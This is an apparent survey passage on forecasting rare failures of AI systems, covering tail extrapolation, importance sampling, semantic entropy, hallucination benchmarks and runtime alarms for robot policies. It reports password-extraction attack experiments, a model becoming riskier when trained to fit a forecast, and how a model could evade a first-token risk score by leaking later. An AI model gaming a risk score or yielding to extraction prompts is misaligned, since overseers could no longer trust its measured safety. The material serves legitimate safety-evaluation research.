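The last term covers kinds of prompt that occur in use but are too rare to appear in the test. Suppose 1 prompt in 3,000 uses an unusual trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 999 prompts has a 72% chance of containing none of them, while a million prompts in use will contain about 333. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts. No calculation on the test results can reveal the gap, as with fog missing from a set of road photographs.

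Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used prompts marked as toxic and computed the score from the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for every one.

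Jones and colleagues used one model and one set of instructions to write all the prompts for each question, so real prompts are probably more varied and more likely to include rare, risky kinds. The different behaviour and the different models could also explain the contrast. Whatever the reason, a developer shouldn't assume that the forecast is cautious just because it usually was for Claude.

### Training the model to fit the forecast

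A natural response is to look for a better forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that this can't always work, because if a model's behaviour on common prompts says little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common prompts can predict the rare ones. They change the model instead:

1. Take a large set of inputs and split it at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment.
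2. Score all the inputs, fit the line to the highest test scores, and forecast the highest deployment scores.
3. Compute the loss, which is a weighted sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and actual scores.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss, with a second term that preserves its ordinary behaviour.
5. Repeat with new random splits and other sets of inputs.

The loss uses lower-ranked deployment scores as well as the highest. The fifth highest of 1,000 scores is roughly what the highest of 200 would be, so one deployment set can be used to check the forecast at many sizes. The loss is weighted so that each order of magnitude in size counts equally.

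If the forecast is too low, training can reduce the error by making the model riskier on the test inputs, which raises the forecast. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, partly because the model got worse. Its highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

Their safeguard filters the training signal so that each score can influence the parameters only in the direction that lowers that score. If the forecast underestimates the risk of a deployment input, training is allowed to lower that input's risk towards the line, but not to raise the line by making test inputs riskier. Because all inputs share the same parameters, an update that lowers one score can still raise another, so the risk has to be measured again after training.

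### Results in a password game and a gridworld

In the main language model experiment, the model received a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Each prompt was an attempt to extract the password, and its score was based on the probability that the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply was the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

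In the second experiment, an agent had to cross an 8 by 8 grid to a goal while avoiding traps it could see. The score was its expected regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible route. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps and the rest had none. The test set had 96 layouts and the deployment set had 1,920, so the test set again usually had no layouts with traps.

The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on passwords or layouts not used in training. Calibration here means correcting the forecast with a formula fitted to past errors.

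| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |
| Training to lower risk directly | below 6 | 15 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for an accurate forecast, plus calibration | about 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold cut in squared error makes the typical error about eight times smaller. In the gridworld, training for the forecast was no better than ordinary training for reward until calibration was added to both. With calibration, the reductions were 52-fold for forecast training and 26-fold for ordinary training. Forecast training also raised the agent's average reward by 27%, compared with 18% for ordinary training, and cut its worst regret to less than a third of the original value.

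The forecasting method was applied to language models first and then to reinforcement learning, while novelty scores and failure prediction went the other way. Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate regret exactly because the gridworld is small. This is impossible for most agents, so they also estimated scores from sampled runs. With one to sixteen runs per layout, the squared error fell by factors of 6.5 to 29.7.

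The 60-fold result is less useful than it sounds because training for the forecast also lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, as did training to lower risk directly. At that point, most developers would care about whether the model still works, not whether the forecast is right to within a factor of ten. The model trained for the forecast replied normally to 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts, compared with at most 9 for the model trained to lower risk directly.

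Part of the gain can also come from narrowing the spread of the risk scores, which shrinks the errors without straightening the tail. On a harder version of the game, the main method reduced the squared error 185-fold. After Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to roughly their original spread, the reduction factor was 0.20, so the error was five times as large as before training. They treat this result as a diagnostic because other ways of rescaling would give different numbers.

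The second version, minimal-change training, addresses both problems. It lets a score that has fallen return to its original value, penalises any rise above that value, and limits how much the spread can change. The squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. After rescaling, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2. The highest leak probability fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of more than 40. These smaller numbers probably better indicate what a developer could gain when the risk remains large enough to matter.

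### Searching for failures with importance sampling

Importance sampling takes the opposite approach and tries to produce as many failures as possible. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often very small language models output a given rare token when fed random text. The models always output their most likely next token. The true rates, measured with 4.3 billion runs per model and type of text, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs, usually too few for random sampling to produce the token even once.

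Their importance samplers drew random text that favoured tokens that made the target output more likely, then corrected for this with importance weights, as Uesato and colleagues did for agents. The sampler that treated each position in the text separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that could find combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

Both beat a method that does not search for failures. That method records the network's internal activity on ordinary texts, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4 billion artificial ones, but it requires assuming that the two parts are independent.

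Importance sampling fails when the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to work out by treating the codes as random. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same small models and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. They also found that the best estimator depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Their own method had less bias, but the one that combines artificial records tends to overestimate, which is preferable if missing a failure is far worse than a false alarm.

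*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole responses. It samples from an altered, less safe version of a model and reweights the results to estimate how often the original would respond harmfully to one prompt. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting harmful responses from the original model. Such estimates could replace the single harmful sentence in the first step of the tail forecast.

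Angell and colleagues used a small test set to predict the worst case among unseen prompts, with good results. However, they had randomly split a set of reworded requests into test prompts and unseen prompts, so most of the unseen prompts were probably rewordings of requests in the test set. There were also only about twice as many unseen prompts as test prompts.

A small test can also miss a risky kind of prompt. For one model in the study, the estimated chance of a harmful response to one request rose from about 1 in a million to 19% after an ordinary rewording.

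An altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by reversing the effect of a model's safety training, then extrapolate back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled responses, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. But when failures took several forms, the altered model did not always reproduce them all, and simple reweighting sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates. Liu and colleagues avoid altering the model. They pause it partway through its responses, copy those that seem likely to end in failure, and reduce the weight of each copy to compensate.

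| | Tail extrapolation | Importance sampling over prompts | Importance sampling over responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Failure probability for the riskiest of n prompts | Share of prompts that cause a failure | Failure probability for one prompt |
| Does the test have to produce failures? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What has to hold | The tail stays straight and the test contains every risky kind of prompt | The search reaches every common way of failing | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original |

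Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous even in a test. This argument is strong for an agent with access to real systems, but weaker for a model whose text nobody outside the laboratory will read. For such a model, importance sampling is probably the better choice if the developer can run it, because it doesn't depend on a straight tail. The developer can also use each method to check the other. If a search finds a prompt far riskier than the extrapolated line predicts, and such prompts could plausibly occur in use, the line is wrong.

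### Training against a risk score

A risk score can stop measuring risk after a model is trained to lower it. In the password game, the score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by starting with a harmless word and revealing the password afterwards. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained models never leaked it, which is reassuring about this simple kind of evasion, but a model could evade a score for "harmful advice" in far more ways than a score for one exact word. Developers should keep some measurements out of training and use them only for checking.

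The experiments were also small. Schwarzer and Niekum trained language models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the scores covered a single token or one episode in a grid. A first attempt with the largest model reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.44, partly because that model revealed the password almost every time on many prompts. With stricter instructions and new attack prompts, the error fell by a factor of at least 131 at all four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the method works for a long conversation, or for an agent whose failure depends on hundreds of actions.

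Training also needs scores for sets of inputs as large as the simulated deployment. A developer who has these for one deployment can look up the highest score, so the method is useful mainly for making many later forecasts from small tests. New kinds of input remain a problem. When the test prompts came only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from stronger types, training still improved the forecast about 59-fold, but it used samples of the stronger attacks.

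An operator can check the forecast during deployment without retraining anything. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest risk score among real prompts and using the line to predict how long the deployment can continue at low risk. For example, the operator can use the first 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest score among the first 10,000, then check the forecast once all 10,000 have arrived. If the highest score is well above the line, the cause could be chance or a new kind of prompt, and reading the few riskiest prompts is a quick way to find out which.

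## Measuring uncertainty when many answers are right

Members of an ensemble can disagree because they lack training, but also because more than one answer is right. If two routes around an obstacle are equally long, some well-trained agents will go left and others right. An observer who sees only their moves can't tell whether this or insufficient training explains the disagreement.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation with Overlapping Alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Roza and Roscher, 2022) proposed a correction for agents in a small grid world. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many collisions that correction would prevent.

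### Two routes around an obstacle

Eilers and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps to move up, down, left or right towards a goal on a 10 by 10 grid with ten randomly placed obstacles. They then tested the agents with a line of familiar obstacles plus one obstacle of a new kind.

There is no average of "left" and "right", so Eilers and colleagues counted how many agents chose each move and took the variance of the four counts. A high variance means agreement. For an ensemble of eight agents, it works like this:

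| Votes for up, down, left, right | Variance of the counts |
|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 12 |
| 4, 0, 0, 4 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

Even without the unknown obstacle, the agents disagreed along the diagonals leading to the goal, where a vertical and a horizontal move are equally good. Those squares are no more dangerous than any others. The correction therefore compares the scene with a familiar version of itself, in which a known obstacle stands where the unknown one was:

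extra disagreement = (variance with the known obstacle) − (variance with the unknown obstacle)

On a diagonal far from the unknown obstacle, the votes split 4 to 4 in both versions, so the extra disagreement is zero. Next to the obstacle, the votes might go from unanimous to evenly spread, which makes the extra disagreement 12. If the obstacle is on a diagonal, the extra disagreement can't exceed 4 because the agents were already split, so the method is less sensitive there.

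Eilers and colleagues considered every position of the agent and the unknown obstacle. They assumed the agent would avoid the obstacle whenever the score exceeded an alarm threshold. They tuned the two alarms to have similar false alarm rates.

| | No alarm | Plain disagreement | Extra disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards per 1,000 | 41.6 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| False alarm rate | – | 11.5% | 11.2% |

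Plain disagreement already detected most of the hazards, and the correction removed more than a third of the rest. The paper's text gives a reduction by a factor of about 1.75, but its figures give 1.6. False alarms hardly changed. If both rates are shares of the same situations, there were still about three false alarms for each collision avoided.

The swap is a bigger difficulty, because someone has to know which object is unfamiliar and have a familiar one to replace it. A robot that could identify the unfamiliar object would have little need for an ensemble. Eilers and colleagues leave the search for a suitable familiar scene to future work.

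The problem is milder if the observer can see how highly each agent values each move. Agents that all value left and right at about 10 agree with one another, even if half of them go left. Counting votes is meant for cases where those values are hidden. Someone who uses a language model through a chat window similarly sees only the answers.

### One fact in several wordings

An operator can ask a language model the same question ten times and check how much the answers vary. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that many sequences of words have the same meaning, so the probability of one sequence reflects both uncertainty about the fact and variation in how it can be phrased.

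Semantic entropy is a way to separate the two. Researchers introduced it in 2023, and it became widely known through a paper by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model usually makes this judgement.
3. Find the share of answers in each group.
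4. Compute the entropy, −(the sum of share × ln(share) over all groups).

The result is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. (Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting answers.)

The table shows four sets of ten answers. The first three are for "What is the capital of Australia?", and the last is for "Name a city in Australia."

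| Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" 4 times, "It's Canberra" 3 times, "The capital is Canberra" 3 times | 1.09 | 0 |
| "Canberra" 4 times, "Sydney" 3 times, "Melbourne" 3 times | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| "Sydney" 10 times | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different Australian cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Entropy over wordings can't distinguish the first row from the second, although the model can evidently answer the question in only one of them. Grouping answers by meaning before computing entropy separates the two cases.

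The grouping can also separate two correct answers if it strictly requires each to imply the other. For example, "in July 1969" and "in 1969" are both correct dates for the first moon landing, but only the first implies the second. Long answers need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person will never imply each other completely. According to *SeSE* (2025), Farquhar's method breaks the text into claims, generates questions about each claim, and averages the semantic entropy of the answers.

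### Ten samples that agree on a wrong answer

In the third row, the model is wrong every time, but its semantic entropy is zero because the samples all repeat a falsehood the network has learned, like ensemble members that share a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues presented semantic entropy as a detector of confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and not of errors that a model has learned consistently.

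The usefulness of semantic entropy therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are arbitrary, meaning that they change from sample to sample. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Its samples vary in meaning on 120 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. An operator who sends those 200 questions to a person catches 60% of the errors, and the model's accuracy on the remaining 800 is 90%, compared with 80% overall. Semantic entropy can't distinguish the 80 errors that remain from correct answers, because the samples agree in both cases. If better training mostly removes the arbitrary errors, the next model will be more accurate, but semantic entropy will detect a smaller share of its remaining errors.

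Ten agreeing samples don't even prove that the model is consistent. It could still give a different answer up to 26% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for a test without failures.

The fourth row has the opposite problem. All ten cities are correct, yet the entropy is as high as it can be with ten samples. The same problem occurred on the grid world's diagonal. Grouping by meaning doesn't help, because the answers have different meanings. A correction like the one by Eilers and colleagues would need a similar question that the model is known to handle well, to show how much variety is normal. For "Name a city in Australia", that question could be "Name a city in France", but it is much less clear what to compare a medical question with.

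### Token probabilities, stated confidence and probes

There are several alternatives to sampling, and each needs a different kind of access to the model.

The simplest measure multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer. This favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of 3 tokens gets 86% and one of 20 tokens gets 36%. Using the geometric mean per token removes that bias but hides uncertainty about individual tokens. If the model gives a probability of 30% to a name in a 20-token sentence and 100% to everything else, the mean is still 94%.

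Stated confidence can be obtained from the model's text alone, by asking the model how sure it is and converting a reply such as "very likely" to a number. *SeSE* distinguishes asking for a score while the model breaks its answer into claims from asking after all the claims are listed. A related method, P(True), asks the model whether a claim is true and uses the probability it gives to "true". These methods can in principle catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, because they ask it a different question. In practice the numbers tend to be too high, as they were when Barkan and colleagues asked models to forecast their success at programming tasks.

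A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity while the network answers. Training one requires access to that activity and a set of answers marked right or wrong. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run.

| Signal | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | One answer and its probabilities | Depends on wording and length |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a way to group them | Misses repeated errors and flags harmless variety |
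| Stated confidence | One more question | Usually too high |
| Probe | Internal activity and marked answers | May not work on new kinds of question |

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that need only a model's text. It rates the amount of computation needed as low to medium for stated confidence and medium for semantic entropy.

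Semantic entropy was the best of these signals in 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues. Its discrimination averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for both the entropy over wordings and a probe.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had the opposite result for probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. The training labels came from a language model that looked up each item on the web. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probe's discrimination was 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy.

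The two results don't directly conflict, because the 2025 probes learned from detailed labels for exactly the kind of error they were tested on, while semantic entropy uses no training. An operator who can collect such labels and has access to the model's internals should probably start with a probe. A probe also works while the model is still writing, whereas semantic entropy requires several more answers first. But a probe is a learned failure predictor, like the assessors trained on test results, so it needs rechecking whenever the questions or the model change.

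### What further training does to calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. The usual loss rewards accurate probabilities, since it is lowest on average when the model gives each continuation a probability equal to its true frequency. Developers then train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, to give answers that people prefer or that pass a test, and this second stage has no such reward.

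Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 60% and answer B with probability 40%, and these are also the chances that each is right. Further training now gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives answer A with probability p, its average reward is

0.6 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1. After enough training the model always answers A. Its accuracy on such questions has gone up from 52% to 60%, but its token probabilities now indicate certainty, and ten samples all agree. The training has removed the variation that both token probabilities and semantic entropy depend on.

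Real training usually stops well short of this extreme. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the calibration error of GPT-4, now an old model, rose on multiple-choice exam questions from 0.7 percentage points after the first stage of training to 7.4 after further training.

Further training can also improve calibration if the reward accounts for it, for example if the model states a probability with each answer and the reward depends on that probability's Brier score.

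### Grading that rewards guessing

The choice of reward matters most for questions the model can't answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most benchmarks reward guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so developers who select models by these scores will favor ones that guess. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it names a date, and no chance if it admits ignorance.

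One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3 × (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%.

OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its own models, both now superseded, on a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA.

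| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone, although three quarters of its answers are false. Its lead of a few points may well come from lucky guesses.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading. A model can also state a falsehood it learned from its training data, and no penalty for guessing will fix that if the model has no sign that it might be wrong.

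### How often leading models guess

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis present a test that penalises wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and the firm runs it on new models. In its launch announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one when the test came out in November 2025.

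Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis describes this as guessing, but the test doesn't measure why a model answered, so it counts a firmly held false belief as a guess and a lucky guess as knowledge. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

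The rates vary widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

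Even a very small model can have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest on the current page, at 8%. More reasoning doesn't always lower the rate, since Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. In the table, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, the rate for Claude Fable 5.2 and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The last column excludes partial answers.

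| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 12 | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. It also has the best net score, 67, compared with 54 for Carbon and 46 for Argon.

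That ranking depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good, Fable, Carbon and Argon score almost the same, with 43, 44 and 42 points per 100 questions. If it does as much harm as ten right answers do good, Argon scores 27, Carbon 12 and Fable −41. A hospital and a quiz app could reasonably choose different models based on these results, though neither should expect its users' questions to be as hard as these.

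It is less clear whether developers have to give up accuracy to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Google seems to have given up some accuracy. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported an accuracy of 50% for Argon, 5 points below an earlier Gemini model and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. Argon's net score was 42, nearly equal to GPT-6 Astra's 43. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because some of the guesses a model stops making would have been correct.

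Those figures come from the first version of the test. Argon's rate was 15% on that version and 4% on the current one, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Removing them doesn't obviously explain the drop, since models give few wrong answers to easy questions, and GPT-6 Astra's rate moved by only one point. A ten-point difference between two models tested on different versions may therefore mean little. Memorised questions seem to be a smaller problem. Artificial Analysis compared public questions with ones it keeps private, and the average net scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points.

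Operators can add their own check instead of relying on a model to decline to answer. If a model guesses a lot, they could sample several answers to each important question and refer the question to a person or a web search when the answers differ in meaning. This would catch many arbitrary guesses but miss false beliefs, so it is worth testing first on a few hundred questions with known answers. Checking single answers is not enough for an agent that takes many steps.

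### Essays and images

All these methods assume that we can tell which answers are right, or at least which ones mean the same thing. For an essay on the causes of the First World War, neither is possible. Ten essays will never imply one another, so each forms its own group, and the semantic entropy is 2.30 whether the essays are excellent or dreadful. Ten pictures of a red bicycle will also differ from one another regardless of their quality.

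Splitting the essay into claims helps with part of the problem, because an operator can check the dates and quotations one by one, as with a biography. But an essay's argument can be bad even if every claim in it is true, and two historians may disagree about whether the argument is bad.

When a task has many right answers, evaluators often ask people which of two outputs they prefer. Artificial Analysis does this for interactive 3D scenes that models build from a written brief. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1318 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1271. On the usual scale for such ratings, that difference means people would prefer the first model's scene about 57% of the time. This percentage is not the probability that a scene is good enough to use, because both scenes might be, or neither.

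The operator can forecast reliability again by settling for a narrower requirement. A shop that needs pictures of bicycles can check whether each bicycle has two wheels and the right colour, and forecast how often the model will get both right. It could also forecast the share of customers who will like a picture. But if half of them like it and half don't, knowing more about the model won't settle whether the picture is a success.

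## Runtime alarms for generative robot policies

Robots also do tasks that have many right answers, and a failing robot may have to stop within seconds. A runtime alarm compares an uncertainty score with a threshold while the robot works. If the score exceeds the threshold, the alarm stops the robot, switches to a fallback controller or calls a person.

### A threshold for each step

Engineers at General Atomics, which makes uncrewed aircraft, tried this on a simulated aircraft that has to get past a radar without triggering it. Bryant, Gleason and MacAllister (2024), in *Uncertainty Aware Distributional Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, trained an ensemble of networks to estimate the range of rewards that each turn could lead to. The ensemble gives both an epistemic and an aleatoric uncertainty for each turn. Krupani, Bryant and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Uses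 in Reinforcement Learning Both Training and Deployment*, proposed an alarm based on these numbers:

1. After training, calculate the mean and standard deviation of each uncertainty over the stored training data.
2. During flight, express each new uncertainty as a number of standard deviations above that mean.
3. If it exceeds a threshold, for example one standard deviation, switch to a fallback or notify the operator.
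4. Return control to the agent when the uncertainty falls below the threshold again.

Krupani and colleagues' simulated demonstration was simpler. It used only aleatoric uncertainty, with a threshold of 0.6 on a scale normalised over all states and a fallback that steered towards lower uncertainty. They show one flight path and give no success or false-alarm rates. They acknowledge that high aleatoric uncertainty doesn't mean the agent is acting badly. Flying near a radar is risky for any pilot, and the agent's choice may still be the best one available.

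A threshold of one standard deviation is too low for a run of many steps. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of ordinary steps exceed it, so a flight of 20 independent steps has a 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%, chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that chance to 5%, the threshold must be 2.8 standard deviations for a flight of 20 steps and 3.5 for a flight of 200.

Even those thresholds depend on doubtful assumptions. Krupani and colleagues note that uncertainty can't be negative, so a gamma distribution may fit it better than a normal one. With the simplest gamma distribution, the exponential, a threshold of 2.8 standard deviations gives a 36% chance of a false alarm over 20 steps, compared with 5% under a normal distribution. Successive steps also tend to have similar scores. If all 20 steps of a flight had the same score, the one-standard-deviation threshold would cause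 a false alarm on 16% of flights, compared with 97% if the steps were independent. The share of steps above the threshold doesn't show where between these extremes the true rate lies.

### Switching controllers in a chemistry laboratory

Brief peaks in uncertainty won't trigger an alarm that requires several recent uncertainty scores to be high. *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of alarm for a robot arm that handles glassware in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Up to 15 networks are trained to imitate demonstrations, each on a random quarter of the data. The robot carries out the average of the networks' proposed actions, and the variance of those proposals is the uncertainty score.

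Each action consists of seven numbers, each with its own variance threshold, set at a percentile of the variances in successful runs. A rule-based backup controller takes over when more than two of the seven numbers have at least 8 of their last 9 or 10 variances above their thresholds. Jones and colleagues chose 8 by trial. When one high variance was enough, the F1 score was 0.67 on every task, the score of an alarm that flags every run when half of them fail. With 8, it was between 0.87 and 0.91.

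The table shows success rates over 300 simulated runs. Figures before the arrow are for the learned policy alone, and figures after it include the backup controller, with thresholds at the 90th percentile.

| Networks | Lift an object | Move it to another instrument | Insert a vial in a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 68% | 21% |
| 5 | 83% → 96% | 64% → 94% | 52% → 60% |
| 10 | 93% → 96% | 69% → 96% | 55% → 67% |
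| 15 | 92% → 98% | 83% → 97% | 42% → 68% |

Adding networks didn't always help. Jones and colleagues suspect that averaging 15 proposals made the insertion movements too small, so the robot ran out of time.

Switching raised the success rate in every case, but Jones and colleagues don't report how often the backup controller succeeds by itself. If it is better than the learned policy, switching at random moments would help too. The alarm missed some failures, such as a vial sitting slightly crooked in the rack, and the backup could not complete the task once a vial had toppled out. In the lifting task, a badly timed switch sometimes tipped the object over. The researchers also ran the system on a physical robot but give no success rates for it.

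### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal calibration sets the false-alarm rate for a whole run directly. Suppose an operator has recorded 99 successful runs and will accept false alarms in 5% of future successful runs:

1. Find the highest score in each of the 99 runs.
2. Sort these 99 maximum scores.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th smallest.
4. Raise an alarm if the score goes above the threshold at any point in a new run.

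If a new successful run is like the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with n runs and a target rate δ, the threshold is the maximum with rank (n + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, and steps within a run can depend on one another.

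*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets its thresholds from run maxima in this way, with a target of about 10%. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) instead calibrates a novelty detector on single transitions from one state to the next. If 1% of ordinary transitions trigger such a detector, a run of 100 independent ordinary transitions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

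A target false-alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 calibration runs. Tests on real robots often use only ten, and even setting the threshold at the highest score in those ten runs allows a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11, or 9%. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the operator might have recorded. For one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 2 percentage points.

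The 5% false-alarm rate depends mainly on new successful runs resembling the calibration runs, so it no longer applies if someone moves the camera or changes the glassware. Because the calibration uses only successes, it doesn't measure how well the score detects failures. A score made of random numbers would meet the 5% target but detect only about 5% of failures.

### When several motions are acceptable

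Many recent robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations. Each time they receive new camera images, they generate a short sequence of actions, and the robot carries out the first few before the policy generates a new sequence. Diffusion policies build the sequence by refining random noise, much as GenCast does with weather. Vision-language-action models take an instruction in words as well as images. Either kind can generate quite different motions from the same images, because the people who gave the demonstrations did the task in different ways.

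Disagreement between sampled motions can be harmless, as it was between the agents in the grid world. Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle, and half of its sampled motions go 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right. Every sample is a good plan, but their standard deviation is 10 cm. If the samples were instead spread evenly from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, many would hit the obstacle, but the standard deviation would be only 5.8 cm. Ranking the two cases by variance would therefore make the safe one look riskier.

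Entropy ranks them correctly. If the 20 cm is divided into ten equal bins, the good plans fill two bins, for an entropy of 0.69, while the even spread fills all ten, for an entropy of 2.30. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use a score of this kind in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. They calculate it separately for each future time step and add up the results, because estimating the entropy of whole sequences would take far too many samples.

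Another approach is to check whether the policy keeps to its plan. If it generates 16 actions and the robot carries out 8, the other 8 cover the same moments as the first half of the next sequence. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) samples many sequences each time, measures the statistical distance between the old and new samples for those shared moments, and adds up the distances over the run. The total is high when a robot wavers between left and right, but not when it puts an object in the wrong place without wavering. Agia therefore also has a vision-language model watch a video of the run and judge whether the robot is making progress. The combined system is called Sentinel.

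Novelty scores can also help, but a policy may cope well with an unfamiliar scene. Römer and colleagues measure novelty by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of the images, and raise an alarm only if both novelty and entropy have been high over a short period.

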